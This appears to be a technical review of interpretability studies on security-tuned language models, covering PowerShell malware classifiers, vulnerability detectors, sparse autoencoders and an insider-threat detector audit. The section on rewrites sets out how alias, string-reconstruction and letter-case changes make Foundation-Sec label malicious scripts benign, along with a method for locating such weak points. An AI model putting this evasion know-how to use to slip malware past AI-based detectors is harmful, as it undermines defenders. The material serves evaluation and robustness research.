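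| `Invoke-Expression` (runs text as code) | 18 | −1.46 | 50% |
| `-EncodedCommand` (runs an encoded command) | 7 | −1.41 | 0% |

The average mostly reflects `DownloadFile`, where scores fell furthest but only a fifth of the verdicts changed. For `Invoke-Expression`, a much smaller fall changed half of the verdicts, probably because the two groups started with different scores. A script with a score of 8 can lose 5 points and still count as malicious, while one with a score of 1 no longer does after losing 2.

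Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a measure like the decision score for finding components, but a count of changed verdicts is better for checking whether a proposed circuit is complete. The route carries about three quarters of the average decision score, but it is clearly incomplete because 70% of the verdicts did not change. Other heads or feed-forward blocks must have been enough to preserve those verdicts, perhaps as backup pathways.

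Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the score can also fall because of general damage to the model, which pushes its two answers closer together and moves the score towards zero. The fall from 4.71 to 1.10 is therefore more informative when compared with the effects of interventions of the same size on other heads.

The write-up leaves some doubt about what Fetterman did, because its definition of patching doesn't seem to match the direction of the effect it reports. It reports a falling score on malicious scripts, which one would expect after copying activations from the harmless script into the malicious script's run. That tests whether the route was necessary, but Fetterman describes the route as sufficient. Showing sufficiency would require copying activations from the malicious script into the harmless script's run and finding that the harmless script's score rises.

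Two of the four reported routes also list the same four heads, but their results differ. One is labeled "Top-5" and the other "H2-free", so the first was probably meant to include a fifth head, L12H2. That would fit Fetterman's remark that L12H2 weakens the patching effect, since the "Top-5" route changed about 78 verdicts and the "H2-free" route about 87. Neither problem affects the compact route's list of heads, but anyone repeating the experiment would need the corrected details.

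### What differs between the two models

Llama uses much the same route. Its most common early head was also L0H11, which appeared in 14 of the 18 pairs in the initial search, and its strongest late heads are also in Layer 12. Within that layer, Foundation-Sec relies most on L12H15, L12H5, L12H4 and L12H28, while Llama relies most on L12H28, L12H4 and L12H3.

On a subset of 74 pairs, patching a short route changed 24 of Foundation-Sec's verdicts and 11 of Llama's. Patching a broader group of heads changed 36 of Llama's verdicts but only about 25 of Foundation-Sec's. Fetterman concludes that security training kept Llama's circuit and concentrated it in fewer heads.

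The counts of changed verdicts exaggerate this difference. Llama's average score for malicious scripts was 8.15, against 3.75 for Foundation-Sec, so Llama's score can fall further before its verdict changes. The share of the score that the short route removes is a fairer comparison. It was about 60% for Llama and, on the full set of 293 pairs, 77% for Foundation-Sec. The pairs aren't the same, but the figures still suggest some concentration.

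When a rewritten script fooled Foundation-Sec into a "benign" verdict, the Layer 12 heads still responded much as they had to the original, so evidence of malice was present inside the network. The feed-forward blocks changed more. According to Fetterman, those in Layers 0 to 12 reverse or override the evidence before the state reaches Layer 13.

Reversing a signal and overriding it are different mechanisms, and the order of the layers limits which one is possible. Layer 12's own feed-forward block is the only one that runs after the Layer 12 heads and before Layer 13, so it is the only one that could reverse those heads' output. Blocks in earlier layers could change the heads' input or add an opposing signal to the residual stream. If the heads add 3 points towards "malicious" and earlier blocks have already added 4 towards "benign", the total is 1 point towards "benign", although nothing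 reversed the heads' output. Fetterman found no single block that explains the effect and leaves open how it builds up, so in most cases "overridden" is probably a better description than "reversed".

Models without security training also contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) tested six general open-weight models on pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version. The written verdicts of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one about half the time, no better than guessing. A probe on the same model's activations ranked them correctly in just over 80% of pairs.

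The probe's task was easier than the model's, because it only had to rank two versions rather than give a verdict on each. Its rankings also partly reflected the code that patches add, which isn't the same as recognising a flaw. The result still makes Fetterman's account more plausible, since a gap between what a network represents and the answer it gives appears to be common.

The claim that security training caused the change has a more serious problem. Fetterman treats Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the model Cisco started from, but both models come from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B. Only Cisco's model had security training, but Meta and Cisco also trained their models separately to follow instructions, each with its own data. Either difference could have changed how the feed-forward blocks treat a command name.

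The shared route is still convincing because both models could have inherited it from plain Llama-3.1-8B. Tracing the route in that model and in Cisco's security-trained base model, which has not had the instruction training, could show where the differences come from. If Cisco's base model is already easy to fool, the security text is the more likely cause.

### Rewrites that fool the trained model

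Fetterman took malicious scripts that the model classified correctly and rewrote them without changing what they do. To be accepted, a variant had to keep the same addresses, command targets and arguments. One kind of variant, the direct rewrite, mostly replaces a command with its alias or calls a method indirectly. Another, reconstruction, builds a command or piece of text while the script runs, so that it doesn't appear whole in the file. A third changes only the case of letters, which PowerShell ignores in command names.

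| Kind of rewrite | Variants | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias and other direct rewrites | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Letter case | 63 | 9 | 0 |

All 19 misses came from 6 techniques, which together account for 26 of the variants. The other 127 variants fooled neither model, so disguising a script does not generally fool Foundation-Sec. However, it missed every variant of four techniques. Each of those techniques had only four variants, and missing all four is compatible with a true miss rate as low as 40%. The results are therefore good evidence that these weaknesses exist, but not of how often an attacker would succeed.

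The letter-case misses are the most revealing. Unusual capitalisation doesn't change the command for a human reader or for PowerShell, but the tokenizer splits it differently, so the model receives different tokens. Both models use the same tokenizer, so the reason only Foundation-Sec failed must lie in how the two networks process those tokens.

Fetterman also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, instructing the model to judge a script by its overall purpose rather than by individual constructs. Foundation-Sec then caught all the alias variants it had missed, but it began to miss `Invoke-Expression` variants it had caught before. On 43 of the letter-case variants, its misses rose from 5 to 12. Testing the new prompt only on the alias variants would not have revealed these new misses.

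Other models of code have similar weaknesses. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that most of the detectors tested got worse when code was rewritten without changing its behaviour, although one, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) covers deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. On one dataset, a combination of rewrites cut the F1 score of CodeBERT, a small code model, from 94% to 20%. Scores on the original code did not reliably predict which detectors would stay accurate on rewritten code.

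### More brittle, or less suspicious?

This brittleness seems to have come with a benefit, which is Foundation-Sec's higher accuracy on ordinary scripts. It classified all 148 scripts in the 74 pairs correctly, while Llama scored 95.3%, or about seven mistakes. Fetterman says the gain came from harmless scripts, so Llama's extra mistakes were false alarms.

That detail makes the rewrite results harder to interpret. All the rewritten scripts were malicious, so a model that labels more scripts malicious will miss fewer of them, even if it is no better at telling malicious scripts from harmless ones. Llama's average score for malicious scripts was also more than twice as high as Foundation-Sec's. If a rewrite lowered a typical script's score by 5 points in both models, only Foundation-Sec would miss the script, because its score would fall from 3.75 to −1.25, while Llama's would fall from 8.15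 to 3.15.

Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how much this tendency can distort results in vulnerability detection. They compared seven models on six sets of vulnerable and patched functions. A model's F1 score correlated strongly with how often it flagged both versions of a function (a rank correlation of 0.86), but hardly at all with how often it got both right (0.16).

Fetterman could test this explanation by also rewriting harmless scripts and by lowering Foundation-Sec's threshold until it raised as many false alarms as Llama. Any remaining misses would show brittleness that a difference in suspicion doesn't explain. Some would probably remain, because the misses cluster around particular commands, and Foundation-Sec's response to at least one of those commands differs sharply from Llama's.

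The accuracy figures come from tests with the purpose-focused prompt, while the misses in the table come from tests with the plain prompt, so the gain and the loss were measured in different set-ups. If the 74 pairs came from the filtered set of 293, the perfect score may also partly reflect the filter, which removed pairs containing a misclassified script.

Security training doesn't guarantee that a model will detect vulnerabilities better. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven security-tuned models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions. They scored each model by taking the share of pairs it got right and subtracting the share it got exactly backwards, so a model that ignores the difference between the versions scores zero. The seven models scored between −0.03 and +0.04. Some general models did much better, with the best reaching 0.22.

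### Looking for weak points in advance

Fetterman proposes two checks to find which commands a security model handles badly before attackers do. They need only ordinary scripts and access to both models' weights.

One is a linear probe on the residual stream just before Layer 13. For each malicious script, the probe takes Llama's state *x* at that point and predicts *y*, how much a particular Layer 12 head contributed towards "malicious". Fetterman fitted it with ridge regression, which chooses the weights *w* that minimise:

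Σ (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + λ‖*w*‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 4,096 inputs could fit 206 scripts perfectly without learning a pattern that applies to other scripts. Fetterman fitted the probe on four fifths of the scripts at a time and tested it on the rest. For the four main heads, the correlation between predicted and actual contributions was 0.80 to 0.87, so the probe explained about 64% to 76% of the variation.

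This is less impressive than it sounds. The state just before Layer 13 already includes the outputs of the Layer 12 heads, so a probe should be able to recover much of what they added.

The harder test is whether Llama's activations can predict how much Foundation-Sec depends on the Layer 12 heads, measured by how much its score changes when those heads are ablated. The correlation was 0.41, so the probe explained only about 17% of the variation. Fetterman accepts that this is too noisy to judge individual scripts. He proposes running both models on the same ordinary scripts, averaging the probe's output for each command family, and looking first at the families where the two models differ most.

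In the other check, a sign test, Fetterman replaced the numbers representing a suspicious command with an average over the whole vocabulary and measured the change in the decision score. A fall means the command had counted towards "malicious", and a rise means it had counted against. For `Invoke-WebRequest`, the score fell by an average of 1.60 in Llama but rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec, so the command's effect had reversed during training. In Foundation-Sec, the score rose in 14 of the 19 scripts (74%).

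`Invoke-WebRequest` was the only family with a clear reversal, and Foundation-Sec missed all four of its alias variants. Cisco presents the sign test as a way to choose which commands to attack first in testing, but it was a poor guide to where the weaknesses are. Only 4 of the 19 misses were in the family it flagged, and the other 15 were in families it gave no reason to suspect. Four of the seven families had at least one miss, so a family chosen at random would more likely than not have had one.

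The direction of the effect is also puzzling. If the full command name lowers suspicion, replacing it with an alias should make the script look more malicious, yet Foundation-Sec classified the alias variants as benign. Fetterman argues that the alias also disrupts stronger evidence from the rest of the script, and that this loss outweighs the effect of removing the full name. If so, the sign test identified the family but did not predict how it would fail.

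The sign test takes little compute. A reversal is a good reason to examine a command closely, but a family without one still needs testing. A stronger trial would apply the method to a different security model and record the method's predictions before testing the rewrites.

### Heads that seem to recognise safe code

The other detailed study of components concerns vulnerability detection. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) examined Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers and no security training. They gave it 472 C and C++ functions from the PrimeVul collection, half of them vulnerable. They conclude that the model mainly detects signs of safety, such as a length check, and labels a function vulnerable when they are absent.

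The evidence comes from attention patterns. For each head, the researchers compared functions correctly classified as vulnerable with functions correctly classified as safe:

*I* = (*m*_vulnerable − *m*_safe) + 0.5 × (*H*_safe − *H*_vulnerable)

Here *m* is the average of the head's largest attention weight, and *H* is entropy, which is higher when a head spreads its attention more evenly. A negative score means the head focuses more sharply on safe functions. The five strongest scores were all negative, from −0.41 to −0.49, and the researchers call these heads safety detectors.

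Function length could produce the same scores, because a head has more tokens to spread its attention over in a longer function. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that the share of functions in PrimeVul's training set that are vulnerable rises steadily with length, from 0.27% in the shortest fifth to 9.38% in the longest. Al Atiiq and colleagues balanced the number of vulnerable and safe functions but do not mention matching them by length.

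A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Take a head that ignores the code and spreads its attention evenly over whatever it receives. On a safe function of 100 tokens, its largest weight is 0.01 and its entropy is ln 100, or 4.61. On a vulnerable function of 700 tokens, the values are 0.0014 and 6.55. The head's score is then:

(0.0014 − 0.01) + 0.5 × (4.61 − 6.55) ≈ −0.98

This is twice as strong as the best score in the study, from a head that has detected nothing.

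Other results in the study fit this explanation. The researchers counted active units in each layer and found averages of 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. Counts that high almost certainly add up activity over many tokens, so longer functions would have higher counts regardless of what the code contained.

PrimeVul can be used to separate the two explanations because it includes the fixed versions of many vulnerable functions. According to Bian and colleagues, the fix makes the function longer in 81% of training pairs, often by adding a check. In those pairs, the heads should focus more sharply on the fixed version if they recognise safe patterns, and on the shorter, vulnerable version if they respond to length.

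One experiment in the study counts against the safety-detector account. If a head signals safety, removing it should make the model classify more functions as vulnerable. When Al Atiiq and colleagues removed L0H2, one of the five heads, the opposite happened. Of the functions it had previously classified correctly, the model still got 95.1% of the safe ones right but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. L0H2 seems to have helped the model classify functions as vulnerable.

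The researchers also say that vulnerability detection uses only 16% of the model's capacity. That figure comes from tracing how the model processed a single function with a buffer overflow, when 1,597 of the 9,944 nodes examined were active. It is weak evidence of how much of the network the task needs in general.

### Removing a whole layer

In the study, replacing Layer 11's activations with their average over the dataset reduced vulnerability detection from 100% to 6%. The researchers did the same for Layers 6, 7 and 10. The starting accuracy was 100% because they used only functions that the model had already classified correctly.

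| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct | All functions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% | 76.4% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% | 75.7% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% | 48.9% |
| 20 neurons in Layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% | 82.3% |
| Head L0H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% | 85.9% |

The layer percentages fit a set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, so 6% would be 5 functions out of 83. If those were all of the model's correct verdicts, it found only 83 of the 236 vulnerable functions, or 35%. A circuit traced in a weak detector may not resemble the one in a good detector.

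Al Atiiq and colleagues say that removing Layer 11 blinds the model to vulnerabilities. A model blind to them would flag vulnerable and safe functions at about the same rate. If every wrong answer was the opposite verdict, this model flagged 6% of the vulnerable functions and 35% of the safe ones, which is closer to reversing the verdicts. Some of the wrong answers may instead have been neither verdict, in which case the removal damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

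Many layers can be removed with little effect, so a collapse in performance after removing Layer 11 does show that the layer matters for something. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones usually left 72% to 95% of a model's predictions unchanged, except at the start and end of the network. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B could each be removed with little loss.

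But some models have a layer that nearly everything depends on. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) calls these cornerstone layers and shows that removing one can reduce a model to random guessing. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one middle layer from SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, increased its perplexity by more than 63,000%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Removing another layer changed it by less than 1%. Removing the crucial layer would also have made SmolLM2 fail a vulnerability test, but that failure would not have shown that the layer had a specific role in detecting vulnerabilities.

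Al Atiiq and colleagues removed only 4 of Gemma's 26 layers, chosen because activity peaked there, and tested no other task. In another experiment in the same study, they added an average "safe" state to the model's activations on vulnerable functions. This changed the verdict most often at Layer 14, in just over 45% of cases, compared with fewer than 20% at Layers 0 to 9. They never removed Layer 14, so nobody can compare the two methods at that layer.

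The best evidence on whether such results are specific to a task comes from Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They traced circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models, one of which was Gemma 2 2B. They then removed each circuit and measured the damage to every task. For a task *A*, the specificity gap is:

gap = (fall in accuracy on *A* after removing *A*'s circuit) − (average fall on *A* after removing another task's circuit)

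For circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, removing the circuit for a different task did nearly as much harm as removing the right one. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points with one tracing method and 5.4 with another. The circuits overlapped heavily, mainly because they shared the same feed-forward blocks. A whole layer is an even coarser unit, so without a comparison to a second task, the 6% can't be taken as evidence of a vulnerability detector in Layer 11.

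The result for 20 neurons in Layer 7 is more promising. Al Atiiq and colleagues picked the neurons, which are single units inside a feed-forward block, that were most active on vulnerable functions compared with safe ones. Removing them halved the detection of vulnerable functions but left 94% of the verdicts on safe functions unchanged. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but that few of the same neurons recurred across examples. Al Atiiq and colleagues could check their result by removing the 20 neurons during an unrelated task, and by removing 20 other Layer 7 neurons during vulnerability detection.

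Cisco's Layer 12 heads need the same check. Li and Subramani found that the few attention heads shared by circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of Cisco's model, had general-purpose roles. Someone could test this in Foundation-Sec by intervening on the Layer 12 heads while the model sorts phishing emails from genuine ones. If those verdicts change as easily as the PowerShell ones, the heads probably carry a general judgement between two answers, and the computation specific to PowerShell happens elsewhere.

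## Explanations built from learned internal features

An attention head or a feed-forward block usually contributes to many tasks, so finding that Fetterman's Layer 12 heads affect a PowerShell verdict does not show what those heads represent. Single neurons can be just as hard to interpret, because one may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks a model's activations into smaller units by rewriting them as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. If a feature is active mainly on text about downloads, someone can label it "downloads" and list it among the reasons for a verdict.

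### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a model represents far more concepts than its internal state has numbers, but uses only a few of those concepts at a time. An SAE therefore has many more features than the state has numbers. One public SAE for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 24,576 features for a state of 768 numbers.

For the state *h* at one token, the SAE computes a strength *z* for every feature, then tries to rebuild the state from the features' directions *d*:

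*z* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *b*₂ + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns most features off. If only features 12 and 907 are active, with strengths of 3.0 and 0.5, the rebuilt state is *b*₂ + 3.0*d*₁₂ + 0.5*d*₉₀₇. Training adjusts *E*, the directions and the constants to minimise the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

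Minimising the squared error makes the copy more accurate, while the penalty keeps the list of active features short. With λ at 0.8, a feature with a strength of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.4, so using it helps only if it lowers the squared error by more than that. Some SAEs have no penalty and instead keep the *k* strongest features at each token.

The copy is never exact, which matters when a researcher edits a feature to see what it does. Putting the rebuilt state into the model would also discard everything the SAE missed, and that loss could change the verdict by itself. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, describe an edit that avoids this problem. It changes the strengths from *z* to *z*′ and adds only the difference to the original state:

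*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *D* is the table of all the directions. To remove a feature, the researcher sets its strength in *z*′ to zero.

### How features get their names

SAEs have too many features for people to name by hand. Researchers usually collect passages on which a feature is active and have a language model describe what the passages have in common. They then check whether another language model can use the description to predict where the feature will be active in new text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat these descriptions only as hypotheses.

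*DECODE* (2026), by Kim, Lee and colleagues, assesses the descriptions of all 16,384 features in one SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Three experts each gave a final category to 85 to 106 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. This process rated 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and found no coherent pattern in most of the others. These shares are rough because the classifier supplied most of the judgements. On a set of difficult features, its labels agreed poorly with labels that one researcher had chosen with a language model's help.

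Examining one feature at a time misses some faults. One expert found a feature that was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. A feature for suspicious downloads could have similar gaps. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps by generating new passages similar to the ones that activated each feature. Of 1,347 features with excellent description scores, only 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer, but the problem got worse in larger sparse autoencoders.

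A good description score is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and their features worked about as well for editing a model's answers. On artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced most of the variation in the data.

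The features an SAE finds also depend partly on the random starting point of its training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that reappear across training runs have better descriptions than those that do not. An inspector could train a second SAE and check whether the features in an explanation reappear. SAEs may not be necessary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description of a model's computation based on its ordinary neurons can be just as sparse.

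Even a well-named feature may have little effect on the output. Researchers often rank features by how closely their activity tracks some behaviour, then remove or strengthen the top ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that such a ranking does not in general determine what removing a feature will do. In one example, a model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed this, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. Guo, Li and Chen picked that example after seeing the results, but the general pattern held in four models. When removing a feature had any effect, predictions based on its activity got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's gradients.

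### Finding bugs in Java functions

The first test of SAEs on software bugs used this kind of ranking. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, ran pairs of buggy and patched Java functions through GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2B. Neither model had any extra training. For each feature *j* of a public SAE, the researchers measured how much its strength differed between the two versions, averaged over *N* pairs:

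Δⱼ = (1/*N*) Σ |*z*ⱼ(buggy) − *z*ⱼ(patched)|

They used the features with the largest differences as inputs to a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees. For comparison, they fine-tuned three small transformers (GraphCodeBERT and two sizes of ModernBERT) on the same functions and trained simple classifiers on word counts.

| Dataset | Bugs | Best reported F1 with SAE features | Model that supplied the features |
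|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub bugs from 2023 | 90 | 0.89 | Gemma 2B |
| Defects4J, from open-source projects | 488 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
| HumanEval, with artificial bugs | 162 | 0.67 | Gemma 2B |

These scores all beat those of the fine-tuned transformers, but they are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested on a fifth of each dataset, which is about 36 functions for the GitHub bugs. A classifier that found 16 of 18 buggy functions and raised two false alarms would score 0.89, and one more miss would lower that to 0.86. Half the HumanEval functions are buggy, so a classifier that called every function buggy would also score 0.67.

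The fine-tuned transformers were a weak comparison too, because they had so few examples to learn from. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing SAE features with a classifier trained directly on the model's activations. The Java study did not make this comparison, so the useful information may have been easy to read from the activations without an SAE.

The features also explain less than their scores suggest. In one example, a function builds the address of a database and adds a slash at the end even when no database name follows. Feature 6111 of GPT-2 Small was more active where the function joined pieces of the address. That is the right place to look, but the patched version also joins text there, so the feature's activity does not identify the mistake. The extra slash is also an ordinary bug and not an obvious security flaw.

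The formula for Δ has a similar weakness because it ignores the direction of each change. A feature that rises by 2 in half of the patches and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same score as one that always falls by 2, though only the second is a consistent sign of a bug. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, because earlier work found equally interpretable features in untrained models.

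*SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) developed the approach into a vulnerability detector by training the SAE and a classifier together on labelled code. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model with these additions outperformed 34-billion-parameter ones. They also describe a "vulnerability signal", the difference between the average activations on vulnerable and safe code, which they say is descriptive and not causal. If vulnerable functions are longer on average, as they are in PrimeVul, some of that signal could reflect length.

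In both systems, a classifier outside the language model gives the verdict. The features can help explain that classifier, but they do not show how the language model would reach its own verdict. Angdembay's audit of insider-threat detectors, which distinguishes association from dependence and support, instead covers features offered as explanations of a language model's own score.

### A score for unusual days

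The audit used CERT, a collection of simulated workplace logs with scripted incidents in which workers misuse their access. The main detector is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the days of workers with no recorded misuse. Each day is a text that begins with a profile of the worker, including their place in the organisation and simulated personality traits, and then lists their activity. The detector's score for a day *x* with *T* tokens is how poorly it predicts that text:

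*s*(*x*) = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

If a text had three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their losses would be 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61. The score, their average, would be 1.80, with most of it coming from the least likely token. A high score means the day was hard to predict, not necessarily that anything malicious happened.

The formula includes both the profile and the activity. Angdembay split the score into these two parts and measured how often an incident day scored higher than a normal day. The usual measure compares days from all workers, while the within-worker measure compares each insider's incident days only with that person's own normal days.

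| Tokens counted in the score | All workers together | Within each worker |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Counting only behaviour improved the within-worker ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders, so part of the original score reflected who the worker was rather than what they did. The usual measure is a poor test of whether a detector can pick out one person's bad days, because 99.5% of its comparisons are between different people.

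A profile can affect the ranking of one person's days even though much of it stays the same. One reason is that the score is an average over tokens, so the profile has more weight on quiet days. Suppose a worker's profile has 40 tokens with an average loss of 3.0. On a quiet normal day, 40 activity tokens have an average loss of 1.0, and the score is 2.0. On a busy incident day, 160 activity tokens have an average loss of 1.5, and the score is only 1.8, even though the behaviour is more unusual.

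Changing the score does not remove the profile's influence on the model. When Angdembay replaced a worker's profile with someone else's, the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting the same activity, while the original Qwen model was unaffected. This influence may be fair, since accountants and engineers open different files, but a worker who challenges an alert should know that the detector judged their activity in light of their profile.

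### Choosing five features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Angdembay trained an SAE on the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' internal states. The SAE had 8,192 features, with at most four active at each token. The explanation was the five features whose average strength on incident days most exceeded their average on a reference group of other workers' days.

The choice of reference group had a large effect. In a second release of the CERT data, which has only five insiders, changing the group or weighting each insider equally replaced many of the selected features. The five features originally selected were active on only 14 of 73 incident days not used in the selection, and those 14 days came from two people. Features chosen with equal weights were active on 39 days across all five people, but they were more active on incident days than on normal days for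 only three people and less active for the other two.

The main data had a similar problem. Among the insiders used for selection, a single person accounted for 83% of the activity of one of the five features, so a label such as "insider behaviour" could describe one worker's habits. Angdembay kept the five features and disclosed the problem, because choosing new ones after seeing the results would have undermined the later tests.

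### Removing the features

Angdembay then removed the five features from the detector's internal state. On incident days, the loss on behaviour rose by 0.0044 per token, so the average probability the detector gave to the correct token fell by about 0.4%. The effect is small, but its 95% interval (0.0018 to 0.0073) excludes zero, so the detector used the features to predict behaviour.

The features seem to help predict activity in general. Compared with removing five other features, removing these had an effect that was 0.0046 smaller on incident days than on matched normal days, with an interval from 0.0006 to 0.0094. If the features represented misuse, the effect should have been larger on incident days.

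An earlier analysis had seemed to show that copying the features' values from ordinary workers' days "repaired" the model's predictions on incident days, but it used the best result among many donor days. This claim also failed when Angdembay corrected the data and averaged over all the donors. Values from ordinary workers then gave worse predictions than values from other insiders, relative to the comparison features.

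The comparison with five other features was imperfect because those features were active at different points in the text. Angdembay edited them at 7,394 tokens, and the selected features were active at only 68 of those. The two removals could therefore differ in effect because of where the edits were made. A better control would edit the same tokens in nearly the same way but leave the selected features alone.

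### A control edit and the need for a metric

Angdembay built such a control. At each token, it must keep the selected features at their original strengths, give the other active features the strengths they have after the removal, and be no larger than the removal. Many edits meet these conditions, so Angdembay takes the one most similar to the removal. The features' effect, θ, is then:

θ = (change in loss after the removal) − (change in loss after the control)

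"Most similar" is undefined without a metric, which sets how much a change in each neuron counts. Angdembay used two standard metrics. The raw metric counts every neuron equally, while the scaled metric measures each change relative to that neuron's typical size. A small change to a neuron that hardly ever varies is therefore minor under the raw metric but large under the scaled one.

A hypothetical model with two neurons shows why this matters. Removing a feature lowers neuron 1 by 2 and neuron 2 by 1. Each unit taken from neuron 1 raises the loss by 3, and each unit taken from neuron 2 lowers it by 2, so the removal raises the loss by 6 − 2 = 4. The SAE computes the feature's strength from the sum of the two neurons. A control that keeps the feature's strength unchanged must therefore lower neuron 1 by some amount *a* and raise neuron 2 by the same amount, which raises the loss by 5*a*.

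If neuron 1 has *w* times the weight of neuron 2, the most similar control is the one that minimises *w*(2 − *a*)² + (1 + *a*)², which gives:

*a* = (2*w* − 1) / (*w* + 1)

| Weight of neuron 1 relative to neuron 2 | *a* | Loss change after control | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.49 | 0.80 | 3.98 | 0.02 |

The same feature is removed in the same way in every row, but a modest change in the weights makes the effect disappear, and the opposite change nearly doubles it.

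### The tipping radius

The tipping radius is an estimate of how far the metric has to move before the effect disappears. Angdembay calculates the distance between two metrics by taking the change in the logarithm of each neuron's weight and subtracting the smallest change from the largest. A distance of 0.4 means that the relative weight of any two neurons changes by a factor of at most e^0.4, or about 1.49.

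Let *c*ⱼ be the rate at which θ changes as the log-weight of neuron *j* increases, and let ‖*c*‖₁ be the sum of these rates with their signs ignored. To do the most damage within a distance *r*, someone would raise the log-weights by *r*/2 for every neuron where that lowers a positive θ, and reduce them by *r*/2 for all the others. The total change is (*r*/2)‖*c*‖₁. Setting it equal to the size of the effect gives the tipping radius:

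*r*\* = 2|θ| / ‖*c*‖₁

In the invented model, θ is 1.5 when the weights are equal, and the rates are −3.75 and +3.75. The tipping radius is 2 × 1.5/7.5 = 0.4, which corresponds to the weight of 1.49 in the table. Because the formula treats the response as a straight line, it predicts an effect of exactly zero at that point, but the true effect is 0.02.

Finding this worst-case metric requires knowing how each neuron's weight affects the result. An auditor who tried random changes would probably miss it. With two neurons, randomly raising or lowering each weight has a one-in-four chance of producing the damaging combination, but with hundreds of neurons, the random changes mostly cancel out. If *n* neurons matter equally, a random move as far as the tipping radius typically changes the effect by only 1/√*n* of its size, which is 5% for 400 neurons. In the language models Angdembay tested,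 the effective number of neurons was between about 200 and 1,800.

### Results from 34 runs

Angdembay tested the prediction in 34 runs of seven language models, each time rebuilding the controls with the worst-case metric and running the model again. Every run used both standard metrics as starting points, giving 68 results. In the table, the tipping radius is a percentage of the distance between the two standard metrics. A negative value for the effect left means the effect reversed.

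| Model and text | Runs | Tipping radius | Effect left | Largest change from a random move | Results clearly erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B detector, CERT | 1 | 2% | −37% to −36% | 3% | 2 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B detectors, CERT | 5 | 2–15% | −37% to 42% | 17% | 0 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B detector, CERT | 1 | 74–93% | 39% to 96% | 19% | 0 of 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B detector, real login records | 1 | 8–10% | −9% to −8% | 28% | 0 of 2 |
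| General models, CERT | 3 | 2–5% | −3% to 0% | 7% | 6 of 6 |
| General models, web text | 5 | 2–18% | −65% to 5% | 10% | 8 of 10 |
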